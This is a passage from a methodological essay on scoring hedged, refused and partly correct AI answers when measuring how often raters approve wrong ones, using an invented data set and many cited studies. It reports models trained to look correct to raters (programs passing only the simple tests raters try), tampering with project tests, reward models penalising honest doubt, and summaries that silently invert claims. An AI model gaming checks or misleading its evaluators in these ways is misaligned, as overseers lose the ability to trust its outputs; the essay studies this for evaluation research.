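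In the invented data set, the choice reverses the direction of the result. Both rows of this table exclude refusals from the false positive rate.

| Treatment of hedged wrong answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as incorrect | 28/60 (46.7%) | 56/110 (50.9%) |
| Left out with the refusals | 22/40 (55.0%) | 53/100 (53.0%) |

Raters have not become easier or harder to fool, although the rate at which they approve wrong answers rises slightly in the first row and falls slightly in the second. The first row rises because there are fewer hedged errors, which raters approve less often than other wrong answers. The second row leaves those errors out, so only the falling share of partly correct answers affects the rate, lowering it by two points.

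A rule that excuses hedged errors should at least treat hedged correct answers the same way. If both count as refusals, a model that hedges everything gets no credit, so it can't game the score that way. But the rule then discards correct information that many users would want, because it scores a correct "almost certainly 1883" the same as "I don't know".

### Scoring doubt as a forecast

A middle course is to treat the caveat as a probability and score it as one would score a weather forecast. Suppose the model states a probability q that its answer is right. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The cost of the answer is the squared error,

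cost = (q − a)²,

which forecasters call the Brier score. A wrong answer given at 60 percent costs 0.36, and the same answer at 95 percent costs about 0.90. A right answer costs 0.16 at 60 percent and almost nothing at 95 percent.

The best policy is to state one's real probability. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can't reduce p(1 − p) by changing its stated confidence, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Hedging every answer therefore no longer helps. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always states 60 percent confidence has an expected penalty of 0.17 per answer, compared with about 0.05 if it stated 95 percent.

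Squared error has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It could give an absurd year with zero confidence and achieve a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer, so that

reward = a − (q − a)².

An honest model's expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². It grows with the chance of being right, so the model should give its best answer and report its real confidence in it.

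Damani and colleagues show that not every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities works here. The logarithmic score does not, because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaces squared error, a model that is exactly half sure of its best answer can expect 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so it would score better by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

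They also used the squared-error reward to train a model with about seven billion parameters on questions that require several facts. They removed some of the passages needed to answer so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. It answered 62.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.0 percent for a model rewarded only for right answers. Its average squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

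The figure of 0.37 is also the second model's error rate, and a model that always claims complete certainty gets a score equal to its error rate. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore be seen as forecast scoring that treats every answer as certain.

Most caveats contain no number, so someone has to translate the words into a probability. Yeh and colleagues stress that readers interpret the same phrase differently. If one reader takes "probably 1885" to mean 60 percent and another takes it to mean 90 percent, the squared error for a wrong answer is 0.36 or 0.81. They therefore represent each reply by a spread of perceived probabilities, which they estimate by having three small language models rate how confident the reply sounds, three times each.

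These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). This figure may be somewhat inflated, because the raters' instructions include human ratings of hedging phrases from the same paper. Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure that penalises a wrong answer more heavily when readers agree that it sounded confident. They present it as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it as a training target.

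Suppose readers of the invented data set take a flat assertion as 95 percent likely to be correct and a hedged answer as 60 percent. Excluding refusals and partly correct answers, the average squared error rises from 0.21 before training to 0.42 after it. The increase reflects the model's shift from caution to confident mistakes, and calculating it doesn't require classing a hedged error as either an ordinary error or a refusal. But the score measures only the model's answers, so it can't show whether raters have become easier to fool.

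### How people respond to doubt

Caveats matter to a study of raters only if the raters pay attention to them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more and less assertive replies and asked people to mark the errors. An assertive tone made people less likely to notice factual errors, so their ratings partly reflected tone.

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested caveats more directly in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with the system less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people relied less on wrong replies, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not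 clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

This supports the assumption in the invented data set that raters approve hedged errors less often than confident ones, but not the specific figures of 30 and 50 percent. It also weakens the claim that readers skip caveats. The difference between the two wordings complicates coding rules, because a single "hedged" class would mix caveats that change people's behaviour with caveats that may hardly affect it.

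In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people made more realistic estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

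A caveat can lower approval without improving raters' judgement. If it made raters reject more answers, right and wrong alike, the false positive rate would fall, but so would the share of correct answers they approve. A study should therefore include hedged answers that are right, which the invented data set leaves out for simplicity. It should also show the same wrong answer to some raters with the caveat and to others without it. Models tend to hedge on harder questions, where raters may also find errors harder to spot, so comparing the hedged and confident errors a model happens to produce can't isolate the effect of the wording.

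### How model judges respond to refusals

Model judges also have trouble scoring cautious replies. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave models part of each of 14 historical autobiographies and had them predict how the author would respond to situations described in the parts withheld. Five judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI compared each prediction with the author's own words and scored it from 1 to 5. The lowest score was for replies that refused or were badly wrong, so every refusal should have received a 1.

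Gulaya audited 192 refusals, identified by phrases such as "I cannot confirm". Their mean score was 1.27, and most scored between 1 and 1.5. But 18 of them (9.4 percent) averaged 2 or more across the five judges, and six of those averaged 3 or more. One refusal, about the nineteenth-century nurse Mary Seacole, mentioned related facts and averaged 2.8.

The problem was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose refusals were more elaborate. In a smaller set of its replies, 26.3 percent of refusals scored 2 or more. Gulaya noticed that the model often described plausible behaviour before declining to predict, and concluded that the judges were giving credit for the description.

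Longer replies also scored better when the models had no information about the author, with a correlation of 0.60. That figure covers all replies, including real predictions, so it doesn't prove that longer refusals score better than short ones. The correlation was close to zero when the models received facts about the author.

Two further checks suggest that padding alone is not the explanation. When Gulaya added generic filler to perfect answers, the three Anthropic judges still gave them full marks, while GPT-4o lowered its average score to 3.35. Among refusals from models with access to a memory system, those that quoted the retrieved facts scored no better than those that didn't. The judges may have been responding to an impression of informed caution, whether or not the refusal quoted any facts.

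Sometimes caution was the right response but still scored badly. One question asked how Elizabeth Keckley, a formerly enslaved woman who became Mary Todd Lincoln's dressmaker, explained her decision not to visit her mother's grave. In the passage used as the answer key, Keckley writes that she gave the people around her no explanation. Models given a description of how she reasoned declined to invent a motive, and their average scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. Gulaya argues that this reticence was true to Keckley, but the scoring scale could not reward it.

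### Approving the claim or approving the caution

Approval from human raters can be ambiguous in the same way. One rater may approve "I think it was 1885, though I may be misremembering" because they believe that the bridge opened in 1885. Another may doubt the year but approve because the model admitted that it might be wrong. If raters are asked only whether the reply is correct, both approvals count as false positives, although only the first rater has come to believe something false.

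Suppose that in the invented data set raters were endorsing the caution in 4 of the 6 approvals of hedged errors before training, and in 2 of the 3 afterwards. If we count only approvals of the claim and leave refusals out of the rate, raters accept 24 of 60 wrong answers before training (40.0 percent) and 54 of 110 afterwards (49.1 percent), a rise of 9 points. The rate rose 4 points when every approval counted, and fell 2 points when hedged errors were left out altogether.

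Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking raters two questions. The first is which year they now think is right, or how likely 1885 is to be right, and the answers count toward the false positive rate. The second is whether the model expressed a suitable amount of doubt. Those answers are better compared with how often the model is right when it uses that wording, because the amount of doubt can be suitable even when the year is wrong.

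## Where a partly correct answer belongs

A reply with several claims, hedged or not, can be right about some and wrong about others. In "John Roebling designed it, and it opened in 1889", only the year is wrong. Evaluators can count this reply in four ways.

| Treatment | How it counts the reply |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Incorrect, because one part is wrong |
| Middle class | Partly correct, a class of its own |
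| Fraction | Half of a correct answer |
| Claim by claim | One correct claim and one incorrect claim |

### All-or-nothing

All-or-nothing grading suits answers whose parts depend on each other. If the answer is a program, for example, the user usually needs all of it to work, and a bug in one function can spoil the output of the rest.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave models a compiled program and its documentation and had them write source code that behaves the same way. A model resolves a task only if its program passes every hidden test, and the median task has 770 tests. Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, but they warn that a single failure can point to a fundamental flaw and that the share doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. According to *AgentTime* (2026), other coding benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE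 v1.1, also score each task as 0 or 1.

The rule can hide large differences. None of the nine models in *ProgramBench* resolved any of the 200 tasks, so all scored zero, although the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of tasks. A study of raters that applied the rule would count all of these programs as incorrect, and approving a program that failed one test in 770 would count as the same mistake as approving one that failed every test.

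The result also depends on how many tests the researchers write. An extra test can change a program's label from correct to incorrect, but never the reverse. If raters approved that program, their approval now counts as a false positive, even though they did nothing differently.

### A class in the middle

Giving partly correct answers their own class lets approvals of them be counted separately from approvals of plainly wrong answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) uses two such classes for proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A correct proof gets 7 points, an "almost" correct one with minor errors gets 6, a "partial" one that is mostly wrong but has some relevant results gets 1, and an incorrect one gets 0. Expert graders may also give any other whole number from 0 to 7.

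Adding a third class for partly correct answers gives graders another boundary to disagree about. Besides deciding whether an answer is fully correct, they must decide how much it has to get right to count as partly correct rather than incorrect.

### A fraction

The simplest fractional score is the share of tests passed. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a patch that fixes seven of ten target tests scores 0.70, even though the task remains unresolved.

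Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use a more elaborate version for 100 tasks in which a model has to change an existing codebase. Each task has criteria with weights that add up to 1. Writing wᵢ for the weight of a criterion and cᵢ for the score on it,

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ...

with two exceptions. If the change fails a "blocker", a criterion that the task's author considers essential, the score can't exceed a cap such as 0.60. If it fails a "gate", for example by altering the project's own tests, it scores 0. A change that earns 0.85 on its criteria but fails a blocker might therefore get 0.60, and one that tampers with the tests might get nothing.

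Partial credit can separate models that all-or-nothing grading lumps together. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8 percent of their runs. With partial credit, they scored between 32 and 40 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored clearly higher than the other three. This advantage can disappear once models solve most tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports that giving credit to solutions that fell short of the reference solution did not help distinguish leading models, but giving credit for beating it did.

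Part marks are harder to assign in a proof because one mistake can invalidate everything after it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs to test automatic graders. They took off more marks for errors in fundamental steps, since a gap there typically leads to lost marks on later steps too. Even with a marking scheme, their two experts gave exactly the same mark only 58 percent of the time.

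The same mark can also represent different degrees of correctness on different scales. Luong and colleagues give a "partial" proof 1 point out of 7, or 14 percent. *PACE* (2026), on research-level problems, gives 3 or 4 points out of 7 to a substantive partial result that leaves an essential part unresolved. *QEDBENCH* (2026), on university mathematics, gives 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in the exposition. A study that counted any proof above half marks as "correct" could get quite different results depending on which scale it used.

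### Claims judged one at a time

Long factual answers may contain dozens of claims, and one wrong date hardly makes the whole answer false. Evaluators therefore split the answer into claims and check each against a source. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out the usual measures. If S of an answer's N claims have support, and K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage, then

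precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. *Beyond Precision* (2026) makes recall more specific by checking which important facts the answer covers.

Precision and recall distinguish a wrong part from a missing one. Suppose a question asks for the bridge's designer and opening year, so K is 2. The reply "John Roebling designed it" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Adding "and it opened in 1889" lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 0.5. All-or-nothing grading marks both replies incorrect, but only the one with the wrong year can give a rater a false belief. A study of misleading answers should therefore count wrong parts and missing parts separately, for the same reason that it should separate errors from refusals.

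Refusals are a problem here too, because precision can't be calculated for a reply that makes no claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines VeriScore, a tool that checks claims against web searches and gives such replies a precision of zero. On one set of prompts, excluding them raised the score of a method called FAITH from 0.101 to 0.781, which implies that about seven in eight of its replies contained no checkable claim. VeriScore also gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant or repeated, so a model can reduce an error's effect on its score by adding easy, true claims. Where two human annotators agreed about a claim, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. So some replies that it marks as partly wrong must be entirely right, and a rater who approves one of them has not made a mistake.

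Reducing the claims to an F1 score turns them back into a fraction. The stronger reason for judging claims separately is that anyone can later apply a different scoring rule to the stored verdicts without grading again. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,287 criteria for 60 software tasks, covering whether the code works and whether the model honestly reported what it had checked. A grading model marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail without information about its importance. Heiner and colleagues then fail any attempt that misses a criterion in either of the two most serious categories, where a "partial" counts as a miss. Lesser criteria never block a pass. They chose a strict rule because one confident claim that the work doesn't support gives a reviewer reason to doubt the rest.

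Judging each part of an answer separately can miss errors in how the parts fit together. A reply might give the right dates for two inventions and then put them in the wrong order, so the order has to count as a claim too. Yu and colleagues looked only at two-fact questions whose component facts a model reliably knew, and found that models still got between 0 and 47 percent of these questions wrong, depending on their training.

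### Programs that worked in the wrong places

Wen and colleagues graded programs all-or-nothing, but for a few incorrect programs they also report the share of the full test suite that each passed. Each row below covers one problem that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Before training: tests passed | How raters caught it | After training: tests passed | How it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
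| 58.3% | The error was easy to locate in a separate function | 26.8% | Passed every test the rater wrote |
| 0% | It failed the rater's first test | 26.8% | Passed all four of the rater's tests |
| 34.2% | It failed the rater's first test | 44.7% | Passed all three of the rater's tests |
| 58.1% | The rater read the code and saw a missing condition | 32.6% | Passed all three of the rater's tests |

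In the first and last rows, the untrained model's program passed about twice as much of the test suite as the trained model's, but raters recognized only the untrained model's program as incorrect. Training would therefore appear to have made these two programs worse under partial credit but better according to the raters.

The explanation is which tests the programs passed. If a rater's tests were a random sample of the suite, a program that passes 26.8 percent of the suite would have about a 0.5 percent chance of passing four in a row. For the programs in the last two rows, the chance of passing three would be about 9 and 3.5 percent. But raters mostly tried simple inputs, and the training had given the model full reward for passing the two simplest tests. Partial credit weights every test in the suite equally, while a rater's chance of noticing an error depends on the three or four cases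 they try.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who might have found the bug by reading had to rely on tests. In the last row, the rater of the untrained program needed no tests.

These cases don't show how often the share of tests passed and the ease of detection diverge, because Wen and colleagues picked them as illustrations. Giving raters ready-made tests may not help. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, the statements in a test that a program has to satisfy. They judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both.

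### False positives on a sliding scale

The term "false positive" needs a new definition when correctness comes in degrees. Let g be the degree of correctness, from 0 to 1. One solution is to choose a cut-off c and treat every reply with g below c as incorrect:

false positive rate = approved replies with g below c / all replies with g below c.

The choice of c changes how the programs above are scored. If a program must pass every test, all eight are incorrect, and the raters wrongly approved only the trained model's programs. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the two untrained programs that passed 58 percent count as correct, and the raters who found real bugs in them were wrong to reject them. With a cut-off of 25 percent, all four of the trained model's programs count as correct, and approving them is no longer a mistake. Few people would accept a cut-off that low for software, but requiring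 every claim in a long biography to be right could leave almost no correct answers.

The alternative is to plot the share of replies that raters approve against the degree of correctness, g, without a cut-off and with one curve for each version of the model. If the trained model's curve is higher at low values of g, raters approve a larger share of its bad answers than of equally bad answers from before training. The invented data set has only three points to plot if a partly correct answer counts as 0.5 and refusals are left out because they have no degree of correctness.

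| Degree of correctness | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16/40 (40.0%) | 38/80 (47.5%) |
| 0.5 | 12/20 (60.0%) | 18/30 (60.0%) |
| 1 | 72/80 (90.0%) | 72/80 (90.0%) |

The curve changes only at zero, where the trained model gives fewer hedged answers and more confident ones. A single false positive rate would not show where the change occurred.

Researchers who record raters' confidence can also use ROC curves. A standard ROC curve, described in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019), assumes that the truth has two values and shows how the true and false positive rates change as the threshold on a score moves. With graded truth, there is a separate curve for each cut-off that divides the levels of correctness into two groups. This analysis needs many replies at each level, which a study with 250 questions may not have.

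### Raters with a looser standard

A rater who approves "John Roebling designed it, and it opened in 1889" may believe the wrong year, or may have noticed that it looked a little late and decided the answer was close enough. Only a rater who believed the year missed the error, but an all-or-nothing key records a false positive in both cases.

Raters can also relax the standard without meaning to. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who filled in gaps, smoothed over contradictions and accepted speculation as reasonable elaboration when replies were fluent and well organised. They may have been judging whether the reply made sense as a whole rather than whether each statement was true.

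Suppose that in the invented data set, a third of the approvals of partly correct answers came from raters who noticed the error and let it pass. With refusals left out, the rate at which raters missed errors would then be 24/60 (40.0 percent) before training and 50/110 (45.5 percent) after it. Counting every approval as a miss gives 46.7 and 50.9 percent.

The remedy is to have raters judge replies by the same standard as the key. If the key is all-or-nothing, raters should be asked whether every part of the reply is right. If experts mark proofs out of seven, raters should use the same marking scheme, and if the key marks each claim separately, raters should too. Wen and colleagues asked their raters whether the code was correct, while the key required a program to pass every test. A rater could reasonably call a program correct if it works on all ordinary inputs but fails on one enormous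 one. This might account for some approvals of programs that nearly passed, but it doesn't justify approving the four programs in the table, which failed more than half of their tests.

### Counting partly correct answers as correct

A lenient evaluator might count partly correct answers as correct because they give users something true. The table shows the results of this and the other treatments on the invented data set, with refusals counted as incorrect. In the last row, each partly correct answer counts as half an incorrect answer, and each approval of it counts as half a false positive.

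| Partly correct answers | Accuracy before and after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as incorrect | 40% and 40% | 34/120 (28.3%) | 57/120 (47.5%) |
| Counted as correct | 50% and 55% | 22/100 (22.0%) | 39/90 (43.3%) |
| Given their own class | 40% and 40% | 22/100 (22.0%) | 39/90 (43.3%) |
| Counted as half correct | 45% and 47.5% | 28/110 (25.5%) | 48/105 (45.7%) |

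Under the lenient rule, the model appears to improve by five points after training, although it gives no more fully correct answers than before. The gain comes from ten more replies that each contain something false or leave something out.

Critics object that the lenient rule discards the errors raters most easily miss. It removes 12 of the 34 approved failures before training and 18 of the 57 afterwards. In the invented data set, partly correct answers are the easiest errors to miss only because their approval rate was set at 60 percent, but the assumption is plausible. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal social media posts, most with help from an AI assistant that sometimes pointed to the wrong law. The researchers regarded a near miss, a law similar to the right one, as a plausible error that could make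 people more likely to defer to the assistant. People made better choices when the assistant gave arguments for and against several laws instead of recommending one, particularly when its error was a near miss or an overly broad law. The evidence for model judges is more direct. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 93.5 percent of reasoning errors in mathematics solutions with a wrong final answer, but 83 percent in solutions with a right one.

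Neither study quite tests how human raters judge partly correct answers, because a near miss is still the wrong law and Gemini is not a human rater. Wen and colleagues' programs also show that errors aren't always harder to spot when an answer is closer to correct. The difficulty seems to depend on whether the part people check is the part that is right.

The lenient rule doesn't necessarily hide a change, either. In the invented data set, the false positive rate rises by 21 points under it, compared with 19 when partly correct answers count as incorrect. It would hide a change if training taught a model to get the easily checked half of each answer right but not the rest. Accuracy would go up, and the approved errors would drop out of the false positive rate. Giving partly correct answers their own class produces the same false positive rate as the lenient rule but reports those approvals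 separately.

Defenders of leniency can reply that an error matters only if a user would act on it. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) used this idea in *Know Or Not* to grade chatbot answers about Singapore government policies. An answer belongs in the top tier if it would lead the user to do the same thing as the expected answer would, and in the middle tier if it omits only details that wouldn't affect the outcome. Both tiers count as factual. But the instructions are inconsistent about errors. They allow minor imprecision in the middle tier, but elsewhere say that any incorrect information puts an answer in the bottom tier. Under the stricter wording, an answer with the wrong opening year would fail, although one with a harmless omission would pass.

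How partly correct answers are counted can change error rates a great deal without changing which group does better. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery, 5.4 percent of chatbots' answers and 17.3 percent of experts' answers were incorrect. Counting only the potentially harmful or misleading answers lowers the figures to about 2.7 and 9.8 percent, and the chatbots still do better.

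The same error can be harmless to one user and harmful to another. A wrong year doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know who designed the bridge, but it does to someone planning an anniversary. The question therefore has to specify what the user needs the answer for, or the labeller has to guess. If half of the partly correct answers in the invented data set had errors that a user would act on, and raters approved both halves equally often, the false positive rates would be the same as in the half-correct row, 25.5 and 45.7 percent. Real raters might well approve the harmless half more often, which would lower both rates.

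## How changes in refusing and guessing move the numbers

Under most of the coding rules applied so far, the false positive rate in the invented data set changes after training only because the mix of answers changes. The rate is an average over different kinds of incorrect reply, and raters approve some kinds more often than others.

### Splitting a change into two parts

Let sₖ be the share of incorrect replies that are of kind k, and aₖ the share of that kind that raters approve. Then

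false positive rate = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + ...

with one term for each kind of reply that the coding rule counts as incorrect. The earlier formula for refusals is the same sum with only two kinds.

Now write Δ for the change from before training to after it. With sₖ and aₖ at their values before training, the change in the rate is the sum, over all kinds, of

Δsₖ × aₖ + sₖ × Δaₖ + Δsₖ × Δaₖ.

The first product is due to the answer mix and the second to the raters' approval within each kind. The last product, the cross term, is zero unless both have changed, so it has no natural owner. A common convention gives half of it to each side, which works out as

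answer-mix part = sum of Δsₖ × (average of aₖ before and after)

approval part = sum of Δaₖ × (average of sₖ before and after).

Demographers use this method to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. A country can have a higher death rate than its neighbour because its people are older, even if people of the same age are equally likely to die in both countries.

Here is the split for the invented data set, with all failures counted as incorrect. Each contribution is in percentage points.

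| Kind of incorrect reply | Share before | Share after | Approval, before and after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 16.7% | 58.3% | 50% | +20.8 |
| Hedged and wrong | 16.7% | 8.3% | 30% | −2.5 |
| Partly correct | 16.7% | 25.0% | 60% | +5.0 |
| Refused | 50.0% | 8.3% | 10% | −4.2 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +19.2 |

The contributions add up to 19.2 percentage points before rounding, which is the whole rise from 28.3 to 47.5 percent. The approval part is zero because no approval rate changed.

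The total is more informative than the rows. The false positive rate rose largely because confident errors replaced refusals, but the last row seems to show that the loss of refusals lowered it. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so if one falls, another must rise. If each approval rate is measured from the original average of 28.3 percent, the contributions become +9.0, −0.1, +2.6 and +7.6. The total is still 19.2, but the fall in refusals now counts as a cause of the rise, since refusals were pulling the average down.

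The cross term matters when raters' approval rates change too. Suppose raters approved 60 percent of the trained model's confident errors instead of 50. The false positive rate after training would be 64 of 120, or 53.3 percent, a rise of 25 points. The change in mix at the old approval rates accounts for 19.2 points, the higher approval rate at the old shares for 1.7, and the cross term for 4.2. Splitting the cross term equally gives 21.25 points to the mix and 3.75 to approval. Approval's contribution would be 5.8 points if it received the whole cross term and 1.7 if the mix did, so a paper needs to state how it divides the term.

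A real study would also have trouble measuring the approval part. There are only 20 confident errors before training, and raters approve 10 of them. Even with 70 confident errors after training, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the approval rate extends about 25 points in either direction. Raters could have become considerably easier or harder to fool without the study detecting it.

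The split also depends on which kinds of answer it uses. "Confidently wrong" covers both near misses and wild errors, and raters presumably catch wild errors more often. If training raised the share of near misses, raters would approve confident errors more often, and the split would count this as a change in the raters even though it came from a change in the mix of errors within that kind.

### What guessing and hedging do to the figures

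Suppose the 60 questions the model refused before training each had two options, and the model now picks one at random and states it without hedging. About 30 of the guesses will be right. Accuracy rises from 40 to 55 percent, although the model has learned nothing. Depending on chance, the gain could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 points.

The other 30 guesses are confident errors. The model now gives 90 incorrect replies and raters approve 43 of them, so the false positive rate rises from 28.3 to 47.8 percent. Raters approve 142 replies in all, up from 106. The model has only stopped declining to answer, but someone reading these figures would probably conclude that it had become both more knowledgeable and more misleading. Wen and colleagues' reading task avoided this problem because it required the model to choose an answer both before and after training.

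Test designers have long corrected for blind guessing by deducting 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer on a question with k options. With two options the deduction is a full point, so 30 right guesses and 30 wrong ones cancel out. The correction assumes that guesses are blind, so a model that can rule out some options will still gain a little by guessing. On open questions, blind guesses almost never succeed, so guessing adds errors and barely raises accuracy.

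Training a model to hedge moves the figures the other way. If developers teach the trained model to attach a caveat to 50 of its 70 confident errors, the false positive rate falls from 47.5 to 39.2 percent when all failures are counted as incorrect. Raters still approve half of the confident errors and 30 percent of the hedged ones, so the fall doesn't mean they have become better at spotting errors. If the coding rule leaves out hedged errors along with refusals, the rate instead rises from 53 to 56 percent, because partly correct answers now make up a larger share of the answers that remain.

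R-Tuning teaches a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. According to *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, the training examples always give the reference answer, and add "I am unsure" where the model had originally been wrong. The model learns to express doubt while still giving an answer, so the training increases hedged answers under one coding rule and refusals under another.

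### What current models' refusals reflect

At least one of the latest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, declines to answer more often than its predecessor, and its "hallucination rate" on Artificial Analysis's factual questions was far lower. The published figures don't show which part of its training caused this.

Some refusals come from the provider's filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts these separately from refusals the model writes. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusing, the filter blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. The filter therefore produced nearly three quarters of what a user would see as refusals. If a company loosened its filter between two versions of a model, researchers comparing the versions might attribute the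 resulting drop in refusals to preference training.

### What reward models and users favour

Preference training is likely to discourage doubt, because reward models score it badly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, because the hedge warns the reader, but all five scored it lower. Their accuracy in picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer was hedged.

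*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty to the people who supply the preference data, citing evidence that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favored vague statements and jargon considerably more than the judges did. Training against a reward model with both biases could remove "I think it was 1885" and encourage "it opened after many years of construction", which some coding rules count as incorrect and others as not attempted.

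The evidence on how people react to refusals points the same way. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prepared replies that were true, false or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction dropped roughly twice as much from a false answer to a refusal as from a true answer to a false one. Refusals without an explanation averaged about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but only to 1.4 when they were frequent.

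Training with a reward model built from such ratings would teach a model to guess. The participants had not asked the questions and had no stake in the answers, so they may have undervalued a warning that would have saved them from a serious mistake. But most people who supply preference data are in the same position.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses logs of real conversations to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message. A model that samples its words at random will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what users did next. Thirteen combinations of model and conversation log had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023,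 and most of the models are now old. A moderation system had rated the prompts as at least slightly risky, so the results apply more to refusals on policy grounds than to "I don't know".

The same limit applies to a finding more directly about preference data. According to Kireyev, a 2025 analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena found that replies normally won 36 percent of their comparisons, but only 8 percent when they refused on ethical grounds. The comparison doesn't adjust for the kinds of prompt that lead to refusals, but the gap is very large. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on votes from that website.

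### Confident errors from one training stage to the next

Models whose developers have published intermediate versions, called checkpoints, best show what each stage of training does. One such family is Tulu 3, a set of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the second, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. In the third, reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check.

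In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each version of the eight-billion-parameter model 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95 percent.

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before any of the stages | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
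| After imitating examples | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The first two columns are shares of all questions, and the last is calculated from them. Confident errors rose from 63 to 852. Much of that increase came from a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers also increased, nearly quadrupling. But confident answers became less reliable too. Preference training accounts for less than half of the increase, and the stages before and after it also contributed.

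The exact multiples deserve little weight because the paper gives three different counts of confident errors (23, 38 and 63) for the same untrained Llama model, and its tables are inconsistent about whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. The measure also describes the model's internal probabilities, while users see only its words. For example, a model can put 95 percent probability on an answer that begins with "I think".

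In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) study something closer to what users would see. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe, and asked 22 versions of various models for summaries. A grading model sorted the summaries into eight kinds. These included faithful summaries, which keep the claim as written, hedged ones, which weaken it, and "silent inversions", which replace it with its opposite without telling the reader.

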